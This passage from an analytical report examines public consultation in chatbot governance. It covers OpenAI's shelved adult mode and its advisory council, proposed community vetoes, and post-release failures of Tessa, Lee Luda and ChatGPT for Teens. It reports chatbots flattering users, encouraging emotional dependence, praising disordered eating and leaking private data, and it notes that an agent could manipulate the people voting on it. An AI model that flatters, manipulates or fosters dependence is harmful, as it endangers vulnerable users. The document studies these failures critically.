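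The review also shows how much power OpenAI kept. The company was less likely to adopt changes to rules near the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially the platform-level rules that users cannot override. It did not show participants its final proposals to check that it had understood their views. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in.

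### Criteria from the same crowd

*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), used the criteria that participants had written or rated. After cleaning, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Participants looked out for the child, who was not in the conversation. They wanted the chatbot to encourage the parent to express unconditional love, whatever the child's orientation. One version of GPT-5 did this and another did not.

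The way researchers combine criteria can give one person a lot of influence or very little. In the full dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 has a weight of 10. One that 16 people gave an average of 6 has a weight of 6 × 2 = 12. Adding up the ratings would have produced weights of 10 and 96. The fourth root therefore gives a lone participant much more influence than adding would, which helps if she has noticed a real danger but does harm if she is mistaken.

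The shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues say that this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. A developer that used only the shorter version could miss a warning that the full version includes.

The warning may be missing, because only about 17 people responded to each prompt on average, and so few people will often include nobody from the group at risk.

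Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new replies to 140 of the prompts, with 982 raters. Individual raters preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores predicted the raters' combined ranking better than they predicted individual preferences, matching about three-quarters of the ranking's comparisons.

### Meta's community forums

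Participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI studies worked alone. Meta has run group forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants in these forums complete a survey, study prepared materials, discuss the subject online in groups of 8 to 10, ask experts questions, and then retake the survey.

At the forum on chatbots in October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered what principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. Most participants in each country thought that AI had had a positive impact, according to Social Media Today. Most also accepted chatbots that use past conversations or seem human, as long as users know about it.

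NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that the share of the 393 American participants who saw AI's impact as positive rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, a net change of about 18 people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) also surveyed a control group that did not deliberate, which helps to separate the forum's effect from changes in public opinion at the time. Comparing the two groups cannot show whether the forum's materials were balanced. Meta says it developed them with Stanford and other outside experts, but a company that sells AI products has an obvious interest in a forum that makes people like AI more.

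Discussion has a clear advantage over voting because someone who relapsed after following a chatbot's diet advice could explain what happened and might change others' minds. But a random group of 8 to 10 people would rarely include anyone with such a history.

Meta has since held two more forums on AI. In October 2024, it asked 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa how AI agents should personalise their services and interact with users. In November 2025, an "industry-wide" forum asked 503 people in India and the United States how people should use agents and where users see most value in them. The question about value is closer to market research than to a question about harm.

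It is difficult to tell what the AI forums changed. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, wrote that Meta was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could also benefit. Meta's page about the forums, updated in March 2026, gives one example of a resulting product change: a tool that detects speech in public virtual worlds and helps to mute it. That change followed an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse. Meta says its forums often deal with long-term questions and may influence several decisions over time. If so, their influence is hard for participants to check.

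| Exercise | Participants | What they judged | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Short rules for a chatbot | It trained an experimental model on 75 principles |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four replies to each prompt | It clarified a rule on political content, refused tailored political content and postponed erotica |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Principles for chatbots, after discussion | It published the results and said they would inform its products and policies |

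### The missing question about release

All three exercises concerned how a chatbot should behave. None let participants decide whether to release one, and the formats made it hard even to express an opinion on release. Suppose someone in Anthropic's exercise had written "Do not launch a companion chatbot for teenagers until doctors have tested it". A model cannot follow that rule when choosing between two replies, so the moderators would probably have removed it, as they removed the proposal about reporting crimes. OpenAI's participants could rank four replies but could not say that the product should not be available. Meta chooses topics that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product", which would exclude the launch of a particular chatbot.

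Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover public input into organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting people from such input. The invitation to participants was less careful, telling them that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes" of a leading AI lab. The same page explained that the task was to choose rules for a chatbot, so the invitation was not dishonest, but some participants may have expected more influence than they got.

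Asking a representative sample makes sense when a rule affects nearly everyone, as with political neutrality, but less sense when the consequences fall mainly on a few people. STELA therefore recruited people from particular communities, although it chose them by sex and ethnicity rather than by experience of a specific harm.

A developer could turn public principles into tests that a model must pass before release. One principle in the public constitution is that the model should discourage self-harm. People who have been suicidal could help write several thousand test conversations, and the developer could promise in advance not to launch a new version that breaks the principle in more than a stated share of them. People who have been suicidal would also have a much better claim to help set that limit than a thousand adults chosen to resemble the whole country.

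## What happens when a consulted group opposes a launch?

The people whom Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta consulted about chatbot behaviour had no chance to object to a launch. In January 2026, however, a group of OpenAI's advisers opposed the launch of "adult mode", a planned feature that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has since shelved the feature, but the advisers may have had little influence on that decision.

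### From announcement to shelving

OpenAI had been considering erotica since at least May 2024, when it raised the possibility in the first draft of its Model Spec. Joanne Jang, who helped write the draft, said in an interview that people should have "maximum control" as long as they did not break the law or violate other people's rights (Michigan Public, 2024). Altman sounded less keen in August 2025. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he told a podcast he was proud of the company for resisting temptations such as a "sex bot avatar", which might increase revenue but conflict with its long-term goals.

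On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced its eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Within hours, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, starting in December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, he had not warned his staff.

OpenAI missed the December date. In January it briefed the council on the feature, after telling members it intended to proceed. All eight reportedly objected. The Decoder writes that they "voted", while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a unanimous warning. Engadget's version seems more likely, because OpenAI's published description of the council does not mention votes.

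In early March, OpenAI put off the launch again, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. It told the *Journal* that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time, and Futurism reported that the launch was about a month away. On 25 March, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company now wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

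### Dependence and access by minors

The council warned that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to access the chats. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". A perfect age check would keep minors out but would not stop adults from becoming dependent.

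OpenAI checked ages with software that predicts a user's age, not with identity documents. At one point the software misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, so it would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. Many of them would never have asked for erotica. But a 16-year-old who wants it has a reason to try to seem older, so the error rate among those who tried could have been higher than 12 per cent.

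In late March, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported an error rate of about 10 per cent and interpreted it to mean that the software could misclassify one user in ten. This rate is hard to interpret because it combines minors misclassified as adults with adults misclassified as minors. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users, so one in ten would be at least 90 million people. If 12 million of them were minors, the other 78 million would be adults misclassified as minors.

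If ChatGPT treated everyone as a minor unless it was very sure they were an adult, fewer minors would get through, but more adults would have to prove their age or do without the feature. With 100 million young users, even a 2 per cent error rate would let two million minors through. OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. This may well be true, but an ordinary error rate does much more damage in a product with so many young users.

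Later events gave some support to the council's worry about minors. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI released a version for people aged 13 to 17 that restricts romantic and sexual chats, among other things. According to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), the promised safeguards were not working properly when Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of media, tested it. This problem is separate from faulty age checks, because a teenager whom the software correctly identifies may still be poorly protected.

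There is less evidence about dependence. In a September 2025 survey of 1,012 American adults by Vantage Point Counseling Services, nearly a third said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. The survey suggests that such relationships are common, but it doesn't show how often they do harm or whether erotica makes them more harmful. OpenAI said in March that there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". A company could use that as a reason either to run a small trial with willing adults or to wait. The deaths the council member mentioned make waiting easier to defend.

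### The case for treating adults as adults

Altman defended the plan the day after he announced it. In remarks reported by Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared adult mode to R-rated films, which American cinemas do not show to unaccompanied children. He also promised that ChatGPT would still refuse to help users harm others and would treat people in a mental health crisis differently from other users.

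This view has considerable merit. Adults buy erotic novels without consulting a psychologist, and a novelist may want help with a sex scene. A ban to protect the few users who might become dependent makes everyone else give up something lawful. Many participants in OpenAI's 2025 study also favoured allowing erotica, although they were judging single replies, whereas the council was considering months of conversation.

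The comparison with films is weaker. A film ends after two hours and is the same for every viewer, while a chatbot is available all night and answers each user personally. Altman had also said a new version of ChatGPT would act like a friend and seem very "human-like" if the user wanted that. Someone could therefore get erotica from the same chatbot that comforted them after a bad day, which makes the council's concern about dependence more plausible.

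Adults who want erotic chats can also get them from smaller companies, so they lose less if OpenAI refuses to offer them. But a refusal also prevents less harm, because some of these adults will go to a company with fewer safeguards.

### How much did the council matter?

The press accounts describe several pressures on OpenAI besides the council, including opposition from inside the company. Futurism reports that Ryan Beiermeister, who led the team that writes rules for OpenAI's products, told colleagues she opposed adult mode before the company fired her. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

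| Reported cause | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The council | OpenAI now plans to study emotional attachment, which the council had warned about | OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after the January meeting |
| Staff | Employees worried about compulsive use and the loss of real relationships, and a senior employee left over the feature | Some had objected well before March |
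| Training | Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out | This could justify a delay without an indefinite one |
| Age checks | The error rate was still about 10 per cent | OpenAI defended the rate as normal for the industry |
| Investors | Some thought the feature offered too little profit for the risk to OpenAI's reputation | The account comes from two unnamed people |
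| Business focus | OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, in the same week and wanted to drop "side quests" | This does not explain the plan to study attachment |

The council's objection alone did not stop OpenAI in January. It is less clear whether it contributed to the decision in March. The plan to study attachment fits the council's advice and the staff's worries equally well. The senior employee who left said that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

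OpenAI faced so many other pressures that its decision to shelve the feature is weak evidence that the council influenced it. Suppose those pressures alone had an 80 per cent chance of stopping the feature, and a 90 per cent chance if the council's advice also carried weight. Someone who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the advice carried weight should raise that estimate to only 53 per cent after learning that OpenAI had shelved the feature.

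The council may have influenced OpenAI more through newspaper coverage than through its meeting. Its warning became public in March, and OpenAI shelved the feature later that month. Investors already worried about the company's reputation could now read that its own advisers feared a "sexy suicide coach". But those investors had also seen the scandal over Grok, a rival chatbot that produced fake nude images of real people, and OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. Only records of what executives discussed between January and March could show what led OpenAI to shelve the feature.

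### An advisory mandate

OpenAI had not promised the council any power over releases. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that members will advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It also says, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI therefore broke no rules by ignoring the council, which is a reason to examine those rules closely.

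The council had more influence over design. Before formally setting it up, OpenAI asked some of its members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their comments changed the tone of those messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published weeks after the January meeting, credits the council with helping on a "trusted contact" feature, which lets adults choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if they may need support. It does not mention adult mode. A reader who relied on the company's announcements would not have known that the council had opposed it.

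The work on parental controls was consultation on the Ada Lovelace Institute's scale. The January briefing was closer to informing, because OpenAI told the members its decision before hearing their objections.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names the council's eight original members. They were researchers and clinicians, including specialists in child development, depression and the effects of social media. Their expertise was relevant to both objections. But OpenAI did not choose anyone for having been dependent on a chatbot, for being a teenager who used one, or for having lost a child who had used one, and experts cannot always stand in for these people. For example, a former user who had struggled to give up a chatbot companion might have known which messages kept drawing them back.

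In *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), OpenAI writes that its work on young people should be "shaped by those with lived experience, not based on assumptions". It plans to bring together teenagers, families and clinicians to learn how young people use AI, but the plan does not give them a say over launches.

The same announcement identifies Sara Johansen, one of the council's original eight members, as OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy. Her move could bring the council's concerns closer to decision-makers, but advisers who might want a job at OpenAI have a reason to be tactful. OpenAI's page about the council later listed six members, without Johansen or Andrew Przybylski of the University of Oxford.

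The public knows the council's advice only through the press, so it cannot tell whether the members opposed every kind of adult mode or would have accepted one with identity checks. OpenAI could have published the advice with a reply before setting a launch date. The company would still have made the decision but would have had to explain it. Advisers might speak less freely if they knew their words would be made public, so the council could publish a joint opinion and keep its discussions private.

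OpenAI has more detailed arrangements for some technical experts than for the council. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduces four outside organisations that will evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards. The published protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but the announcement of the council contains no comparable terms.

### Binding powers

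In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose giving affected people powers that a company cannot ignore, through "community steering bodies" for high-risk systems. Developers would pay the members and give affected groups authority over what to test and what results a system must achieve before release. Communities would also take part in independent audits, and people harmed by a system would have a way to get the problem put right. Contracts, public purchasing rules or regulation would protect these rights, so that a developer could not withdraw them when they became inconvenient.

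A threshold would have suited the dispute over minors. Suppose a steering body of parents and teenagers had decided that the age check must misread no more than 1 per cent of minors as adults. At 12 per cent, adult mode would have failed, without anyone having to decide whether erotica is good or bad. The test would also be fairly cheap to run. If the software made no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen minors, the tester could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent.

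Dependence is much harder to turn into a threshold. A steering body would have to decide how to tell dependence from enjoyment, how long to follow users and how much dependence to tolerate. Bao and colleagues do not work through such a case. Their experiment tested how four models responded to 91 difficult prompts, so it provides no evidence about how well a steering body would work.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, offer a much more detailed design, intended for AI agents. Each verified person receives an allowance of a special currency. People who benefit from an agent can spend it on letting the agent run, and people whom it harms can spend it on stopping the agent. If the people on one side contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, the strength of that side is:

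S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

The agent may start only if it has passed a separate safety check, its supporters reach a minimum strength, and they beat the objectors by a set margin. The minimum is meant to stop a few people from taking control while nobody else is paying attention. A successful vote produces a digital licence that lets computer chips run the agent for a limited time, after which people decide again. If they refuse, the chips stop running it, so the company cannot carry on as OpenAI did after the January meeting.

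Each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which favours the side with more people. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters win by 100 to 36, although the objector contributed more than their combined 20. This formula defends well against one rich opponent but protects a small group in danger poorly. If 1,000 satisfied users contribute 1 each, their strength is 1,000,000, and ten people at risk would have to contribute 10,000 each to match them. If the system added up the contributions instead, 100 each would be enough.

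Chandra and colleagues restrict their design to agents with a definable community and reversible effects. This excludes adult mode, which could have reached people almost anywhere and which the council feared might contribute to suicides. The researchers also regard it as an unsolved problem that an agent might manipulate the people who vote on it. A companion chatbot would be unusually able to do this because some voters would be in love with it.

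Companies are unlikely to adopt a system of community authorisation just because it is fair. A regulator could require it, or a cooperative could choose it because its members are also its customers. One proposal would make it more attractive by limiting a company's legal liability while it stays within what the community has authorised. That could leave an injured person with less compensation because other people had voted to accept the risk.

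### What could go wrong with a veto

A veto is simpler than a market in votes, but whoever controls the body that holds the veto can abuse it. A developer that appoints and pays the members may choose people who are unlikely to oppose it. Campaigners could also take control of the body. The critics of adult mode included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American group that opposes pornography. If such a group dominated a steering body, it could block erotica that posed no particular danger. To reduce these risks, community organisations could choose the members and an independent fund could pay them for fixed terms, although somebody would still have to choose the organisations.

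A narrow veto is harder to abuse. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes an expert board that could halt the development or deployment of very advanced AI in a single US project. To avoid giving the board too much power, its veto would cover only technical safety, as far as possible, and not geopolitical strategy. Similarly, a community body could be allowed to block a launch because too many minors get past the age check, but not because it objects to adults enjoying erotica.

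Delay can also cause harm. If a steering body took six months to approve the trusted contact feature, some people in crisis would go without help in the meantime. Letting developers make urgent safety fixes without approval would solve this, but a developer might then describe an ordinary product change as a safety fix. A better rule might let the developer act at once and allow the body to reverse the change afterwards.

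The problem gets worse as more groups receive a veto. If ten bodies each independently blocked one launch in ten, about 65 per cent of launches would be blocked. Other people would badly need some of those products, and might have no seat on the body that blocked them.

Bodies that can set conditions on a product have an alternative to blocking it. One prompt used by Bao and colleagues describes a city where 85 per cent of residents want an amphitheatre in place of a quiet park, while elderly and disabled residents fear that it will exclude them. The answer that met all the researchers' criteria recommended consulting the people who objected, then building the amphitheatre with accessible paths and quiet zones. For adult mode, the equivalent might be a written exercise for novelists that has no memory of the user and does not play a romantic partner. That could give some adults what they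 wanted with less risk of dependence.

Where no such compromise exists, a temporary hold would be safer than a permanent veto. A steering body could stop adult mode for six months while independent researchers studied a small group of consenting adults. It would have to give its reasons in writing, and it could renew the hold only if a regulator or another independent referee judged that the results supported those reasons.

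## What happens when affected people are heard only after release?

OpenAI's council objected to adult mode while the company could still hold it back. Developers hear from most people at risk from a chatbot only after its release, when somebody complains, a journalist calls or an outside group publishes its tests. By then, millions of people may have used the chatbot.

### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) is an American non-profit. In 2018 it funded a team that included Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, to look for ways technology could reach people who never get treatment. The team built Tessa, a chatbot that led users through a several-week course on body image. The designers wrote all of Tessa's replies in advance because they thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders.

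WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that this version did some good in a small trial. College students who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than a control group, and the difference was still significant after six months. The same team published another study about bad replies to a few users, which an average improvement can hide. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones." Tessa called it "awesome" that the user could recognise a moment of confidence. Another user, asked for a small healthy eating goal, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them. Tessa gave these replies even though it followed a fixed script, which kept it from inventing diet advice.

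In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa as a free service, added what it called an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could now give replies that nobody had written or checked. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, says NEDA's contract provided for the change. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, told reporters that nobody had informed NEDA of the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives both accounts.

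The upgrade was the release decision that mattered. The trial had tested a program that could only choose among prewritten replies, but users were now talking to a different system under the same name. This was a silent update, in Abraham and Bucknall's sense, and apparently even the organisation whose name was on the chatbot didn't know about it. If Thompson is right, the people who knew most about eating disorders never got to decide on the change, whereas Rauws's account implies that they had agreed to it in a contract without realising what it meant.

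The first known complaint came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, in Massachusetts. Her screenshots showed Tessa urging her to eat "healthy" snacks such as fruit instead of "unhealthy" ones such as crisps. NEDA passed them on, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says the wording came from the prewritten script, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team never wrote it. Ostroff thinks where it came from makes no difference to a reader with an eating disorder.

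Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported a second bad answer, this time from the generative feature. Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means. If he is right, somebody at NEDA had seen an unscripted reply months before the scandal.

Meanwhile, NEDA was closing its telephone and online helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before. It told the helpline staff about the closure on 31 March 2023, four days after they gave notice that they had formed a union. NEDA denies that the two events were linked, and it had other reasons to close the helpline. Contacts had more than doubled since the pandemic began, many callers were suicidal, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply to a message. NEDA has since said that Tessa was never meant to provide the same human connection as the helpline, although its March email to volunteers described a "pivot" to the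 chatbot.

The helpline had between 90 and 165 volunteers at any time, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders and knew what callers asked. One of them, Faith Fischetti, tried Tessa after getting the email and received links unrelated to her questions. NEDA could have asked a dozen volunteers to spend an afternoon testing Tessa before promoting it to their callers.

In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon recommended that she lose one or two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. According to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*, it also suggested where to buy skin calipers, which measure body fat. Maxwell said the advice might seem benign to most people, but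 that focusing on weight loss fuels an eating disorder. She posted about it on social media and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving them, and NEDA and Cass later apologised.

### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. About 750,000 people talked to it in under three weeks. It told a user that it hated lesbians and made hostile remarks about disabled people and other minorities. Some replies contained what looked like real names and addresses. Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021.

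Both faults came from the text Luda picked its replies from, around 100 million sentences that young women had written on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. Scatter Lab had collected them through earlier apps, including Science of Love, to which people uploaded their chats with a partner to learn how the partner felt about them. The person who uploaded a chat had at least accepted the app's terms, but the partner had not and may never have heard of the app. The partners were unusual indirect stakeholders, since their own words could turn up in a stranger's conversation with a chatbot. The country's privacy regulator later fined the company.

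In its apology, Scatter Lab said it had tested Luda for six months and had filtered out slurs as it found them. Such a filter can miss a reply like "I really hate them", which is insulting only in context. A lesbian tester might well have asked Luda about lesbians in her first conversation. The private data needed a different sort of consultation, because someone chatting with Luda cannot easily tell a real address from an invented one. Scatter Lab could have asked a few former partners whether they minded a chatbot repeating their messages, and most would surely have objected.

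Scatter Lab rebuilt Luda before launching it again in October 2022. The new version composed its sentences with a language model, so it no longer repeated stored messages from real people. The company removed identifying details from its training data, added software to detect abusive exchanges, and worked on ethical guidelines with the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a government-funded research body. It also tested the new version with a limited group of users, then a larger one, before the full launch.

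Generative AI was part of the remedy for Luda because composing new sentences made the chatbot less likely to recite somebody's address. In Tessa, the same ability was part of the fault because it allowed the chatbot to give unscripted diet advice. A developer therefore can't classify an upgrade as safe without asking who will use the chatbot.

The relaunch followed a clearly better procedure, but it relied mostly on specialists and on people who wanted to talk to Luda. A trial among fans will find replies that annoy fans, but it may include very few of the people the first version insulted, and nobody whose former partner uploaded their messages, unless the company looks for them.

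### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, while families were suing the company over harm they blamed on its chatbot. It is a mode of ordinary ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, made up of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised that the chatbot would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings, and that it would remind teenagers to take breaks. Parents who had linked their accounts to a child's would receive alerts in some high-risk situations, which now included eating disorders.

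OpenAI did consult people beforehand. The announcement credits teachers, scientists and education specialists with helping build Study Mode, which offers hints in place of answers, and says that experts guided the rules for users under 18. Fried (2026) adds in *Not safe for kids* that the company asked education experts and teenagers about Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default. The clearest evidence that teenagers influenced the product therefore concerns homework. The announcement doesn't credit any teenager who had been through a crisis, or any parent who had needed an alert, with shaping the safeguards for those situations.

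Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT in July and early August, so it could compare the chatbot before and after the launch. Its testers posed as teenagers with suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, psychosis and other problems, then repeated the prompts in the new mode. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all. OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra in September, so a change of model could explain some of the differences.

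On 7 October, the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's AI testing arm, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute called on OpenAI to stop marketing the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them. Bonifacic (2026) summed up the result as failure in five key areas in the Engadget report *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

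| Safeguard | What the testers found | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | More than a dozen newly linked accounts produced none, even after up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Linking takes several hours, and much of the testing came before it had finished |
| Referral to crisis services | ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals that the testers thought necessary | Its own larger-scale data show more hotline details appearing for users under 18 |
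| Automatic switch to teen mode | Accounts registered to adults never switched, even after the user claimed to be 13 | The system weighs several signals, can take two weeks, and adds some protection meanwhile |
| Study Hours | Teenagers could easily leave Study Mode | The flexibility is deliberate |

Some of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused sexual and romantic role-play and generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm, and its answers in a crisis were shorter and better than before. But it still talked like a friend. When a tester wrote that other friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* (Leanne Maxwell, 2026) reports that break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in conversations of about 90 minutes.

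OpenAI's explanation for the missing alerts, that accounts were slow to link, is plausible. The testers received alerts only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and inferred that the system responds more to a long history than to the severity of a message. Slow linking would also explain this pattern, because the older accounts would have had time to finish linking. Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, answered that several accounts had passed the activation period and still sent nothing, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). The two sides could settle this by linking 20 accounts, waiting three days and sending the same explicit message from each.

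Even if OpenAI is right, parents would see the delay as a fault. A father who links the accounts the evening he becomes frightened for his daughter will probably assume the alerts work that night.

The reply about age is harder to reconcile with the launch announcement, which said that users who state an age between 13 and 17 are "automatically placed into ChatGPT for Teens". OpenAI may have meant the age people give when they register, but a parent could easily have thought the statement also covered a child who tells the chatbot she is 13. OpenAI's figures on crisis referrals don't refute the testers' finding, because the company could be showing hotline details more often and still be missing a quarter of the cases.

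ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, and the two announced a joint effort on young people and AI in January 2026. The institute says it keeps full editorial control. The funding probably did not soften the assessment, since OpenAI's product received the worst rating, but Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter rules and so has some interest in finding faults.

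OpenAI already had reason to check the alerts. In November 2025, Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT explicit messages about suicide and self-harm and found that warnings took between 24 and more than 48 hours to reach the parent's account. Some never came, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The same month, Common Sense Media (2025) published tests, done with a Stanford laboratory, in which ChatGPT and three rivals failed to recognise common mental health conditions in young people. Yet Common Sense Media had not had a chance to try the new mode when it launched nine months later, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

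### How complaints reach a developer

A complaint has to pass through several stages before it changes a chatbot. Somebody must recognise a reply as harmful, find out where to report it and keep enough of the conversation for others to understand the problem. The report must then reach someone who can judge the content and someone who can change the system. One of them must also check whether other users are getting similar replies.

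The last step failed with Tessa. NEDA understood eating disorders, but Cass, which had no special knowledge of them, controlled the software. Somebody deleted the advice about snacks that Ostroff had complained about, but Tessa went on to give worse advice about food. A complaint about one sentence should have led to a test with many questions on the same subject.

In March 2025, OpenAI's executives were receiving emails from people who had had strange, seemingly revelatory conversations with ChatGPT. The same month, a study of heavy users gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of suggesting breaks during very long sessions. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that some of their colleagues thought the study too small and badly designed, and that the company took up the idea only months later, after accounts of severe effects on some users.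 The Khaleej Times version adds that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

Complaints work much faster when a fault is obvious to nearly everyone. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it within days, and admitted in *Expanding on sycophancy* that it had not caught the problem before launch. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT was praising them too much. Far fewer would see anything wrong with a limit of 2,000 calories a day, so a complaint about the limit is easier to dismiss as one person's sensitivity.

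The people in most danger may not complain. Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a great secret has no reason to report it, and a girl who gets advice on fasting may be grateful for it. A feedback button under each reply also can't help a mother who finds the conversation after her son's death.

Developers therefore also search conversations for signs of danger. Software flags a chat that seems dangerous, and sometimes a person reads it and decides what to do. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that a small team reviews chats in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and may ban the account. A ban makes sense for a user planning an attack, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes removing access in such cases. It would do much less for a suicidal teenager, who needs another person's help. ChatGPT directs suicidal users to telephone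 helplines, so these users depend on the chatbot recognising their distress.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that searches through millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Better software would help, but rare emergencies are hard to pick out even with a good detector. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves an emergency, and the software catches 95 per cent of emergencies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of other conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 95 emergencies and about 10,000 harmless chats, so reviewers would read more than 100 chats for each emergency. A stricter detector would reduce their work but miss more people in danger.

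Reports from people who know a subject well are much rarer and more likely to be right. A developer could give organisations such as Ostroff's a direct line to staff who can switch off a feature. It could also promise an answer within two days and publish what it changed. Some of their reports would still be mistaken, or would reflect one charity's view of a disputed question, but turning off diet advice for a weekend while somebody checks is a small enough loss to accept. The case for switching off a whole chatbot on one report is weaker, because many users may be relying on it.

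### Would earlier consultation have caught the faults?

| Chatbot | Time until a response | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
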